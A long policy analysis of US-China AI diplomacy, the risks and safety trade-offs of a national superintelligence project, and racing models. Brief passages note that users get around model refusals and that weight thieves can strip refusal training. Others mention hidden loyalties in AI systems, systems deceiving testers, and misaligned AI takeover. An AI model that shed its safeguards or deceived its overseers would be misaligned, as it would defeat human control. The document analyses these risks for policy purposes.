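Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. At their Washington summit in September, they agreed to a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the two countries to meet for the dialogue by November.

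The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise almost identical. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that Washington has begun building superintelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it.

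Trump's use of the term "super intelligence" could make American intentions harder to read. A Chinese analyst who sees it in an American document cannot tell from the term alone whether it refers to a chatbot or an attempt to gain dominance. American analysts already have a similar problem with the Chinese term for AGI.

The "Super Intelligence Force" is similarly ambiguous. In October 2026, Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to Gizmodo. Its name sounds more like a national AGI project than "Genesis Mission" does, and Beijing may find an intelligence chief more worrying than an energy secretary. But naming the force and choosing its leader did not merge laboratories or pool chips, and the leading American developers were still separate private companies at the time.

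The two governments still have to settle what the incident channel will cover. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests they might notify each other when an autonomous AI agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Each government would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Chan expects them to focus on incidents that cause real physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks both leaders should be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

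A working channel for reporting accidents would reduce one of the dangers in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which players treated a cyberattack as an act of war if they thought China was responsible. A text from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, contains a similar warning that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. But Beijing would not learn from such a channel how close an American laboratory was to superintelligence. The channel would also do little about deliberate sabotage, because a saboteur could use it to deny responsibility.

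Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results of the talks might be close to the most the current relationship allows. He thinks cooperation is difficult partly because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. That belief also gives China less reason to attack.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue with China had begun and that the two countries were establishing the incident channel, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He also expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. These talks suggest that both governments would currently rather manage AI's risks together than fight over them, though the United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated for decades while preparing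 for war.

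## Whether a national project could reassure its rivals

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is meant for accidents. It does not cover what an American government would do with a superintelligence that worked as intended, which is what a rival would most want to know.

A supporter of a national project could accept most of the dangers described so far but argue that they come from the project's declared aim and secrecy, not from government leadership. If Washington ran a project to advance medicine and energy, published its rules and admitted foreign observers, Beijing might have little more to fear from it than from OpenAI. The quiet reception of the Genesis Mission partly supports this argument.

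Private ownership may not reassure rivals much. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that played the board game Go better than any human. These writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A government can also bind itself in ways a company cannot, for example by changing the law on who may order an attack.

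Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy research groups, assume the worst case, in which the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage. They ask how it could convince a rival beforehand that it would not "trample" the rival, meaning threaten the rival's survival. They call this strategy restraint. It does not require the United States to stop building powerful AI. They claim only that restraint deserves comparison with the alternatives.

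### Making a promise expensive to break

Because a promise that costs nothing is weak evidence, Patell and Guest turn to costly signals, which political scientists divide into four types according to when the government bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what it does later.

| Signal | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its word | Publicly vowing to use AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
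| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops in a crisis |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base in a country it has promised to defend |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers them if it keeps its word | Placing AI chips under another country's control |

The troops and the base are standard examples of showing a willingness to fight. Sacrifices like these do little to show restraint, because an aggressive government has even more reason to make them than a peaceful one. In an invented example, dominating China is worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and a preventive war would be a loss of 20 for either. The restrained government would sacrifice up to 20 to avoid the war, and the aggressive one up to 120, because avoiding the war would also give it the chance to dominate China. Both would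 sacrifice 15, so doing so would not show Beijing which kind of government it faced.

Tying hands can work because it reduces what the government gains by breaking its word. If the penalty were greater than 100, even an aggressive government would keep its promise, and Beijing would not need to know which kind of government it faced. But the usual penalty is a damaged reputation, and Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other governments might no longer be able to punish a country that had become so powerful.

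With reducible costs, a government puts property at risk instead of its reputation. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States could in principle increase this deposit, known as escrow, until breaking its word was no longer worthwhile. The chips could not be returned on a fixed date, because an aggressive government would wait until then to attack. The United States might also recover them by force, but it would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time, since the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack.

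### Future power and future leaders

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles that affect all these signals. One is the power-shift problem, a severe form of the commitment problem. A sacrifice that is large today may look trivial to a country that superintelligence has made far richer and stronger. For example, a deposit of $100 billion in chips would be enormous now but might be negligible later.

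The type-shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. A president who sincerely means to respect China's sovereignty may leave office before the system is finished, or may think differently once domination becomes easy. In Patell and Guest's formal model, which assumes that an attack would certainly work, a rival holds back only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is no greater than the loss from a preventive war divided by the loss from being dominated. With the earlier example's losses of 17 for attacking and 100 for being dominated, that chance would have to be 17 percent or less. Any project that lasted more than four years would span at least one presidential election, so a cautious Chinese leader could easily put the chance above that.

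Regular diplomacy can help address the risk that a government's intentions will change, since each new administration can renew the assurance. But it cannot show how a government would behave with power that no government has ever had.

### Removing the option

A foreclosure guarantee would avoid both problems by making domination impossible or very difficult, whoever was in office. One example is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. The United States would have to prove that the restriction was real, that it was not building unrestricted replacements, and that such weapons made up most of its arsenal. The weapon would also have to identify attacks correctly, even though both sides would have reason to feed it false information. A narrower limit, such as making missiles disable themselves on entering a rival's airspace, might be easier to enforce because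 each missile would only need to track its location.

The same idea could apply to the AI itself. Developers might remove the capabilities that would help a country dominate others, or train the system to refuse such requests even from its own government. Neither is reliable today, since users often find ways around a model's refusals. Barring the AI from designing weapons would not be enough either, because a system that advances science in general may make discoveries with military uses. The guarantee would also have to cover every later system the AI helped to build. Patell and Guest warn that making such behaviour permanent could prevent developers from correcting a dangerous system, so a measure that reassured China might increase the risk of losing control.

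Patell and Guest also discuss automatic punishments, such as a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres if the United States strikes first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a loosely similar mechanism, under which UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted otherwise. With such a switch, a false alarm or a rival's forged evidence could disable American forces that had attacked nobody. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept mechanisms like these today, and they are not sure it should.

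Patell and Guest's nearer-term proposals are more modest, and some concern the secrecy a national project would probably have. New weapons developed with AI might fall under a Special Access Program, the Pentagon's system for protecting its most sensitive work. The defense secretary can waive normal reporting on such a program, so that only a few senior members of Congress and their staff learn about it. Patell and Guest suggest banning these waivers for weapons derived from AI. They would also give Congress more say over first strikes, though the law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and last only a few hours.

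Rules for AI superweapons could alarm rivals instead of reassuring them. If Washington suddenly wrote such rules, Chinese analysts might conclude that it expected to have these weapons. The rules would cause less alarm if Congress passed them long before anyone thought the weapons were close.

### Why doubt makes restraint easier

Most of these difficulties assume a rival that is sure of the worst. Patell and Guest point out that a real government would probably doubt that a decisive advantage was possible, that the United States was on course to get one, or that it would abuse it. The overall danger is the product of these three probabilities, so each doubt lowers it. In the earlier example, a rival whose attack had an even chance of working held back as long as it put the overall danger below 34 percent. If it was certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, it would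 hold back only if it saw less than a 34 percent chance that Washington would abuse it. The rival might instead see a 60 percent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if so, a 70 percent chance that the United States will get it. It would then hold back even if it were 80 percent sure that Washington would abuse the advantage, because the overall danger would be just under 34 percent.

Modest measures might therefore be enough while it remains unclear whether a decisive advantage is possible and who would get it. Promises might not have to last forever either, if the rival expects to catch up or find another source of strength. But a successful project would remove that uncertainty, leaving only the rival's trust in American intentions to prevent an attack. A government relying on restraint would have to strengthen its commitments as its AI improved, even though it would need other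 countries' goodwill less and less.

A country that is ahead could also avoid adding to its rivals' fears by not exaggerating AGI's military potential, as Mueller advises in his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He admits that the American government has only a little influence over how AGI is described, because AI companies attract investment by promising dramatic change.

### Resilience or exposure

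Mazarr, the RAND analyst who offered an alternative to MAIM, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and to take years to produce new factories and weapons. If so, no single moment would allow one country to dominate the rest. His strategy based on this forecast, "Resilient Equilibrium", combines formal pledges by both countries not to attack each other's AI with public assurances and better intelligence about foreign projects. The United States would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would protect its AI industry and wider society against attack and misuse.

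Mazarr thinks MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War by relying on a standing threat to strike first, whereas peace then depended on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike. His non-attack pledges would also cover an American attack to preserve a monopoly, the danger that Burdette and Demelash warned about. But the power-shift problem applies here too, because an American pledge would be least dependable once the United States had AGI and China did not.

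A national crash programme would undermine two of Mazarr's reasons for optimism. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons, but consolidating the work would leave fewer targets. He also concedes that leaders might act differently if they saw a single, profound threshold ahead, and declaring a sprint for superintelligence would suggest that Washington saw one.

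The AGI Rideout strategy depends less on trust. Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States try to avoid disaster at whatever pace AI develops and keep as many options as possible open to future leaders, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. To do this, it would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is inspired by the changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers.

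Resilience makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it does not make China less afraid of what the project might produce. American countermeasures could add to that fear if China thought they could neutralise its nuclear missiles. If China developed its own countermeasures, it would have less to lose from an American success and less reason to attack. The United States would therefore benefit if China could also withstand the arrival of AGI, but the sponsors of a race for dominance would presumably try to prevent that.

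"Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposes MAIM, would reassure rivals by leaving the project vulnerable to sabotage or attack. It also proposes inspections in which AI tools check a project's work without revealing confidential details. States would make clear which activities would bring a response, put data centres far from cities and reach understandings not to fortify them. China would not have to trust American intentions as long as it could stop the project.

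Mueller sees practical and political difficulties in making American AI vulnerable enough to reassure rivals. The industry is large, much of it has backups, and most of it belongs to private companies. A single national project would solve part of the problem, since the government could leave its own sites exposed. But it would then be asking Congress to pay for a project it had promised not to protect, and a rival could also exploit the exposure to attack for some other reason, such as a war over Taiwan.

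### Secret, open and shared projects

How well these approaches work depends on whether the project is secret, open but under American control, or shared with its rivals. People often call a shared project a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that European countries run together.

| Approach | Secret project | Open national project | Project shared with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patell and Guest's restraint | Mostly fails, because rivals cannot check promises about hidden work | Could work while rivals have doubts, if law and escrow support the promises | Easier, because partners can watch the work and hold some of the chips |
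| Mazarr's resilience and assurance | Protects the project but does not reassure rivals | Could work if the project does not seek a decisive lead | Compatible, though a partner could still leave and race |
| AGI Rideout | Discourages attack if rivals know the project could survive one | Discourages attack but leaves rivals' fears in place | Mostly useful against outsiders and former partners |
| MAIM's inspections and exposure | Fails once the work is hidden or fortified | Could work while the sites remain exposed | Inspection is easier, and the threat applies to a partner that leaves |

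A secret project would be the least likely to reassure rivals, because they may discover it anyway, and any assurance Washington offered afterwards would sound like an excuse. Even AGI Rideout requires some publicity, since rivals must know that backup data centres exist to be persuaded that an attack would be pointless. Washington could reveal that the project had backups without saying where they were.

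An open project would reassure rivals only if they did not find its work threatening. Publishing the budget and admitting inspectors would do little to reassure them if the inspectors found a programme to build missile defences. Mueller also warns that governments interpret new evidence through their existing suspicions and give more weight to actions than to words. American restraint might therefore change Chinese opinion only slightly at first, while declaring a race would confirm what many in Beijing already believe.

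A shared project does the most to reduce the fear of a monopoly, because its members would receive new capabilities at about the same time. But a member could learn from the joint work and secretly continue alone. Ruling this out requires proof that a country has no secret advanced AI system, which is one of the hardest checks Patell and Guest describe. Inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the whole country. If the partnership broke down, each member would also face rivals who knew more than they had before joining.

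Mueller suggests that an international project without China might still reassure Beijing somewhat, if Chinese leaders expected America's allies to restrain it. A club of democracies seeking military superiority, as Dario Amodei has proposed, would probably have the opposite effect.

### Openness and theft

The better rivals understand a project, the easier it is for them to copy or attack it. Mueller writes that sharing technology and developing it openly may reduce suspicion but will also tend to make rivals more capable of attacking. A government that leaves its project exposed enough to reassure others must therefore give up some protection.

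The United States could disclose some information at little risk. Foreign satellites can already see a large data centre, so the government would give away almost nothing by announcing where it was and how much power it used. It could also publish the project's rules, name the officials in charge and explain who must approve military uses. This would help to show what the project was for, though not whether its staff obeyed the rules. Outsiders could check that only if they knew about training methods and test results. These are among the secrets the project would most want to keep from a competitor, along with the model weights, which would be the most valuable of all.

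Limits trained into a model also depend on keeping its weights secure. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes the model refuse certain requests. If Washington trained a model to respect other countries' sovereignty, a thief could remove that training and use the model against anyone. American officials could do the same, so Beijing would need evidence that the model in use was still the one it had inspected. Tools that might provide that evidence without exposing the weights are at an early stage.

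Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control can solve this problem. Civilian and military AI often function identically, so inspectors would need extensive access to a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from valuable markets. Military systems would be much harder to distinguish if a national project developed medicines and weapons with the same model on the same chips. If the government kept its military work in separate facilities, it could open the civilian part to inspectors at less risk, but the military part would still worry its rivals.

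Openness conflicts with security most when the project is trying to stay ahead. A country that has agreed to give up its lead has less to lose if a rival learns its methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, accepts giving up the lead in his "Plan A", according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). The plan is a verified deal in which the United States and China would slow down, be radically transparent and spread AI broadly. Both governments would still have reason to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, but they could show each other's inspectors much more than they safely could during a race.

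## Weighing the safety gains against the risk of conflict

A government that could only partly reassure its rivals might still think a national project worth the danger, because merging the country's AI developers into one project could make it less likely that anyone loses control of a very powerful system. To decide, the government would need to know how much safer the merger would make AI and how much it would raise the risk of war.

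### The case for a single developer

A company that finds a worrying fault in its newest model has to choose between fixing it and keeping up with its competitors. If one project employed everyone in the United States who could build such a model, its managers could fix the fault without falling behind another American company. Consolidation would also stop the most reckless American developer from going ahead alone. When developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious of them can decide the outcome for everyone, a danger that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls the "unilateralist's curse". The paper cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. An American merger would include most of the leading programmes but none of the foreign ones.

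A single project would also be more secure, because it would have fewer systems to protect and more money and government help to protect them. If nobody could steal the model weights, terrorists could not get dangerous models that way, and competitors could not use them to catch up.

The project could then slow down without falling behind. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could use part of it for extra work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He wanted this work done during the intelligence explosion, when systems would be improving fastest and a few spare months would be most valuable. Pooling the country's chips might lengthen the lead.

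A national project would also put someone in charge. If testers found that a system was deceiving them, the president could order a halt, and Congress would know whom to question. With several companies, the government would have to persuade, regulate or sue each of them, perhaps within weeks. Similarly, the people who ran the Intelligence Rising games thought nationalisation coordinated competing developers better than anything else the players tried.

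### How competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small model to show why having more competitors can make a disaster more likely. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

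A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If all of them choose the same level of safety, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises that chance by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing to another team is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

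*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least as large as *en*. More teams make the race more dangerous because each one has a smaller chance of winning, and so has less to lose by being careless. With *µ* set at 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams in the race | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 60% | 80% |
| Three | 33% | 67% |
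| Two | 0% | 50% |

If four American companies and one Chinese developer were racing at an enmity of 1, merging the Americans would cut the risk from 80 to 50 percent. But the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by the enmity between them, and declaring a national race could increase the enmity. If enmity rose from 0.5 to 1 as five teams became two, the risk would fall only from 60 to 50 percent. With only two American companies to merge, the same rise in enmity would increase the risk from 33 to 50 percent.

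Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, but an American company probably minds losing to another American company less than losing to China. A national merger would remove the milder rivalries and leave the most bitter one, so the formula probably overestimates the merger's benefit.

In another version of the model, every team knows how capable the others are, and the most capable team always wins. Its level of safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.8, which means a 20 percent chance of disaster. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead allows more caution. However, a runner-up that hates losing will take bigger risks to overtake, so the leader has to be less careful to stay in front. If enmity doubled to 1, the same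 lead would allow a safety level of only 0.4, and the leader would need twice the lead to be as careful as before. Alarming China would therefore make an American lead less useful for safety, even if China never attacked.

Fewer teams are usually safer, but there is an exception when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only the weaker teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing. This effect dominates when skill matters much more than risk-taking. With *µ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, for example, the risk is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues still favour merging teams in most situations, along with building trust between them. They also found that teams are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This complicates the case for reassuring rivals through openness,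 although they note that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

The model helps explain how a merger could make AI safer, but it cannot be used to weigh that gain against the risk of war because none of its teams can attack another.

### The case against merging

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which describes itself as a rough research note, tentatively concludes that centralising Western AGI development in one project would be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. It also argues that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

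Forethought's researchers expect a merger to reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much, since teams inside one project can still compete. Separate companies also have some reasons to be careful, since they can examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and win customers with safer products. The government could regulate the risks that these incentives don't address. The fair comparison is therefore between a national project and well-regulated companies, if good regulation is achievable. The researchers admit that regulating well is hard, but so is running a national project well, and the same government would be responsible for either.

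The effect on the race with China is less certain. Pooling Western chips could speed up the American project and lengthen its lead, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow it down. China might respond by centralising its own developers, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try harder to steal model weights or to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Forethought's researchers think the race would probably intensify.

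They also doubt that the project would use its lead to be cautious. They think the most valuable time to pause is between human-level AI and superintelligence. If Washington had justified the project as a way to beat China, pausing then would look like giving up. A president could therefore have a longer lead than the companies had but find it harder to use for a pause.

Some security weaknesses grow with the number of projects, and others with their total size, such as the number of buildings and employees. A large enough merged project could therefore have more to defend than the companies it replaced. It might also attract serious attacks before its defences were ready. Forethought's researchers expect its model weights to be harder to steal but more tempting to China, which already has the resources for a determined attempt. The merger would therefore do more to protect the weights from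 weaker thieves than from China.

Having one authority in charge could be dangerous too. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing, and someone could more easily give an AI system a hidden loyalty. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the country as well as foreign rivals, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed. They compare the problem to soldiers receiving illegal orders, and think the system would need principles that overrode its operators' instructions. A secret race would allow little of the time and public debate needed to work out those principles.

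A government could limit the project's power by design. Forethought's researchers suggest confining it to the initial training of models and to safety testing, while private companies adapt and sell systems nearly as advanced. But a government can cancel a policy much more easily than it can create competitors where none exist. The researchers have not seen a convincing explanation of what would stop a project from ignoring its limits once it had enormous power.

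Another of their proposals would keep the companies separate but require them to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. One attraction of a national project is that the government could call a halt, and the approval requirement could give it much of that power. Rivals would not face a single state effort to gain dominance, and the work would not all be in one organisation for attackers to target. The proposal would do less for security than a national project unless the government also protected the companies.

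### A break-even rule

If safety and conflict were the only considerations, a national project would be safer overall when

fall in the chance of catastrophic loss of control > *h* × rise in the chance of major conflict

Here *h* is the harm of the conflict relative to the harm of the AI catastrophe. If the conflict would be half as bad, *h* is 0.5.

Suppose, as an illustration, that consolidation cuts the chance of catastrophic loss of control from 10 to 7 percent and raises the chance of major conflict from 2 to 8 percent. If *h* is 0.3, the project is worthwhile, because the 3-point safety gain is greater than the weighted increase in conflict risk of 1.8 points (0.3 × 6). If *h* is 0.6, the weighted increase is 3.6 points and the project makes the world more dangerous. The break-even value of *h* is 0.5.

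Different assumptions produce very different break-even values:

| Assumption | Fall in loss-of-control risk | Rise in conflict risk | Project is safer if *h* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 points | 6 points | 0.5 |
| The private race already carries a 5% risk of conflict | 3 points | 3 points | 1 |
| Fear of attack halves the safety gain | 1.5 points | 6 points | 0.25 |
| Delay caused by sabotage adds a point of safety | 4 points | 6 points | 0.67 |
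| A faster Chinese programme cancels the safety gain | 0 points | 6 points | No value |

The size of *h* depends a lot on what counts as major conflict. A missile strike on a data centre that ended in a ceasefire would do far less harm than a nuclear war. Suppose the limited conflict has a harm of 0.02 and the nuclear war 0.6. If one conflict in ten became nuclear, the average harm would be about 0.08, and the six-point rise in the example would add only half a point of expected harm. An *h* of 0.3 would mean that about half of these conflicts became nuclear wars.

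People who think an AI catastrophe would mean human extinction, and who care a great deal about future generations, would probably set *h* lower still, since humanity would survive most wars. For them, the project would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of losing control even slightly, so it is more important to establish whether it would reduce that risk at all. If a national project led China to hurry and American officials to refuse to pause, it could increase that risk, and would then be a bad idea even if it didn't make war more likely.

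The safety gain also depends on the starting level of risk. A merger that removed 30 percent of the loss-of-control risk would lower that risk by 3 percentage points if it began at 10 percent, 9 points if it began at 30, and 1.2 if it began at 4. Forethought's researchers put the danger from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which partly explains why they give more weight to the abuse of power. The rule does not cover such abuse, but one could add it as another harm. If consolidation raised the chance of a domestic seizure of power by 2 points, and a seizure were 0.6 times as bad as the AI catastrophe, this would offset 1.2 points of the safety gain. At an *h* of 0.3, the combined harms would then equal the whole gain.

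### What a private race would risk anyway

Only the increase in the risk of conflict counts against the project, because a private race could also provoke a rival. According to *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a race between governments could make great-power conflict more likely than a race between private firms would. But the difference may shrink as superintelligence approaches, because a rival would fear the system no matter who owned it. If a private race already carried a 5 percent risk of conflict, a national project that raised it to 8 percent would add 3 points, not 6. The six-point rise may also be too large because Burdette and Demelash estimate a low chance of war.

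The comparison also depends on whether the private race would end in centralisation anyway. If Washington would eventually take over the companies, as Aschenbrenner expects, waiting would only postpone the national project, perhaps until a crisis. Starting early would give officials more time to build defences and negotiate. Forethought's researchers agree that if centralisation is coming, it is better to push for a good version early, but they do not think it is inevitable. The government could buy what it needs through contracts with several firms. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one, since two can survive if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies.

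### Hurry and secrecy

Besides guarding its sites, a project that fears an attack can try to finish before the attack comes or hide its progress. Rushing leaves less time for testing, while secrecy means fewer outside reviewers and may also keep researchers in one part of the project from hearing about failures in another. Either defence would reduce the safety gains that justified the merger.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains what would be lost with a simple account borrowed from Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI safety. Developers are safe as long as they know how to control the most capable system they have built. Tests can warn them that they could not control the next one, but the warning is useful only if they can stop. A project that expects a missile attack if it waits may be unable to stop, however good its tests are.

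*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a more extreme result. In its model, players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, and deploy their systems early as if there were no danger. It describes actors who regard coming second as infinitely bad and so find it rational to remove safeguards for speed. Few governments would hold that belief so absolutely. But an administration would commit itself to something close to it by asking Congress for hundreds of billions of dollars on the grounds that the country could not survive losing.

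If fear of attack halved the safety gain, the project would no longer be worthwhile even at an *h* of 0.3, because the gain would be 1.5 points and the added harm from conflict 1.8. The smaller safety gain would mean a higher risk of losing control of AGI even if no war followed, so counting only wars would understate the harm of provoking a rival.

### Delay as a safety measure

Sabotage could also, in principle, make AI safer. Proponents of MAIM hope that sabotage, or the fear of it, will hold back superintelligence until states can agree on how to manage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that slower development might help because researchers would have more time with each generation of AI systems before the next one replaced it. They could then learn more from each generation about how to control its successor.

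An attack is a poor way to gain that time. Destroying the chips would also take away the systems that safety researchers are studying. If the attack stops only the American project, the Chinese one may catch up, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model the leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller. The Americans might also rebuild in a hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that hardware and algorithms would keep improving, so deterrence would probably slow AI but not stop it permanently. They also worry that governments in such a standoff would want AI systems that could defeat an enemy, which could encourage the systems to seek power. They cannot say whether deterrence would raise or lower the overall risk of misaligned AI.

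Even if sabotage did improve safety by delaying AGI, this would be an odd argument for the project, because its supporters would be counting the possibility that other countries would stop it as one of its benefits. Both governments could get the same delay more safely by agreeing to slow down, if each could check that the other was doing so.

### Two papers against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is against a country's own interests, even if it is likely to win. They list preventive war as one of five catastrophic risks, defined as risks of an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. The others are a takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse of a system that its owners control, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Solving the alignment problem would remove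 only the danger of a misaligned takeover, so a country that built a perfectly obedient system could still face a war over it.

They also treat nuclear instability as a danger. AI could expose an enemy's nuclear forces, speed up autonomous weapons that might attack command systems, and shorten the time leaders have to decide. A race would make each of these dangers worse by leaving less time to calm a crisis or negotiate. But they decline to say whether a race or MAIM, which also risks escalation, would be more likely to end in nuclear war.

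They adjust a country's payoffs in steps as they make their case, and warn that only the order of the numbers matters:

| Outcome | Case for racing | After adding the dangers of a race | After doubting a decisive advantage | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
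| This country holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even counting the dangers, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the winner might not gain a decisive advantage, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint, but racing is still better if the rival races. Restraint becomes the better choice only when the benefits of cooperation are also counted, and only if the other country is likely to hold back too. The case against racing therefore depends heavily on whether cooperation is feasible, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing an agreement.

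The two also wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, with Matthew Rendall, so the papers are not independent opinions. In the later one, they warn that the United States could lose the race, cause a war that might turn nuclear, or lose control of superintelligence, which they think could be far worse than the other two. They see reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen, but think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into one.

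Under the break-even rule, ranking loss of control so far above war means choosing a low *h*. On its own, this favours a national project if the project reduces the risk of losing control. The three writers oppose a race mainly because they expect it to increase that risk, by taking time and money away from safety research and making it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. They also criticise Aschenbrenner for assuming that the US government would use its lead to improve safety. They write that the current Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

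### Where supporters would disagree

A supporter could point out that both papers are about racing, which a country can do with or without a national project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country races when it makes decisions about AI mainly to get AGI before others. The USCC commissioners' programme would fit that description, since they wanted it "dedicated to racing", but a project that merged the companies to slow them down would not. However, Congress would be much more likely to fund a racing project, and foreign governments could not easily tell which kind they were looking at.

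Supporters would also dispute the claim that no race is under way. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers were releasing many leading models for anyone to use. The 2026 paper still finds no clear sign that China is racing towards superintelligence. A supporter could answer that companies are racing whatever governments do, and that Beijing might start for its own reasons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether the United States should race if China were certain to do so. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because American restraint would make a Chinese race less likely.

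Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a decisive advantage may depend on how far ahead a country is, rather than on reaching a particular level of AI, and that theft or sabotage could keep the gap small. Like Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence, their argument weakens both the case for racing and China's reason to attack. A critic who says both that AGI will not bring dominance and that China will go to war to prevent American dominance has to explain why Chinese leaders would be so mistaken.

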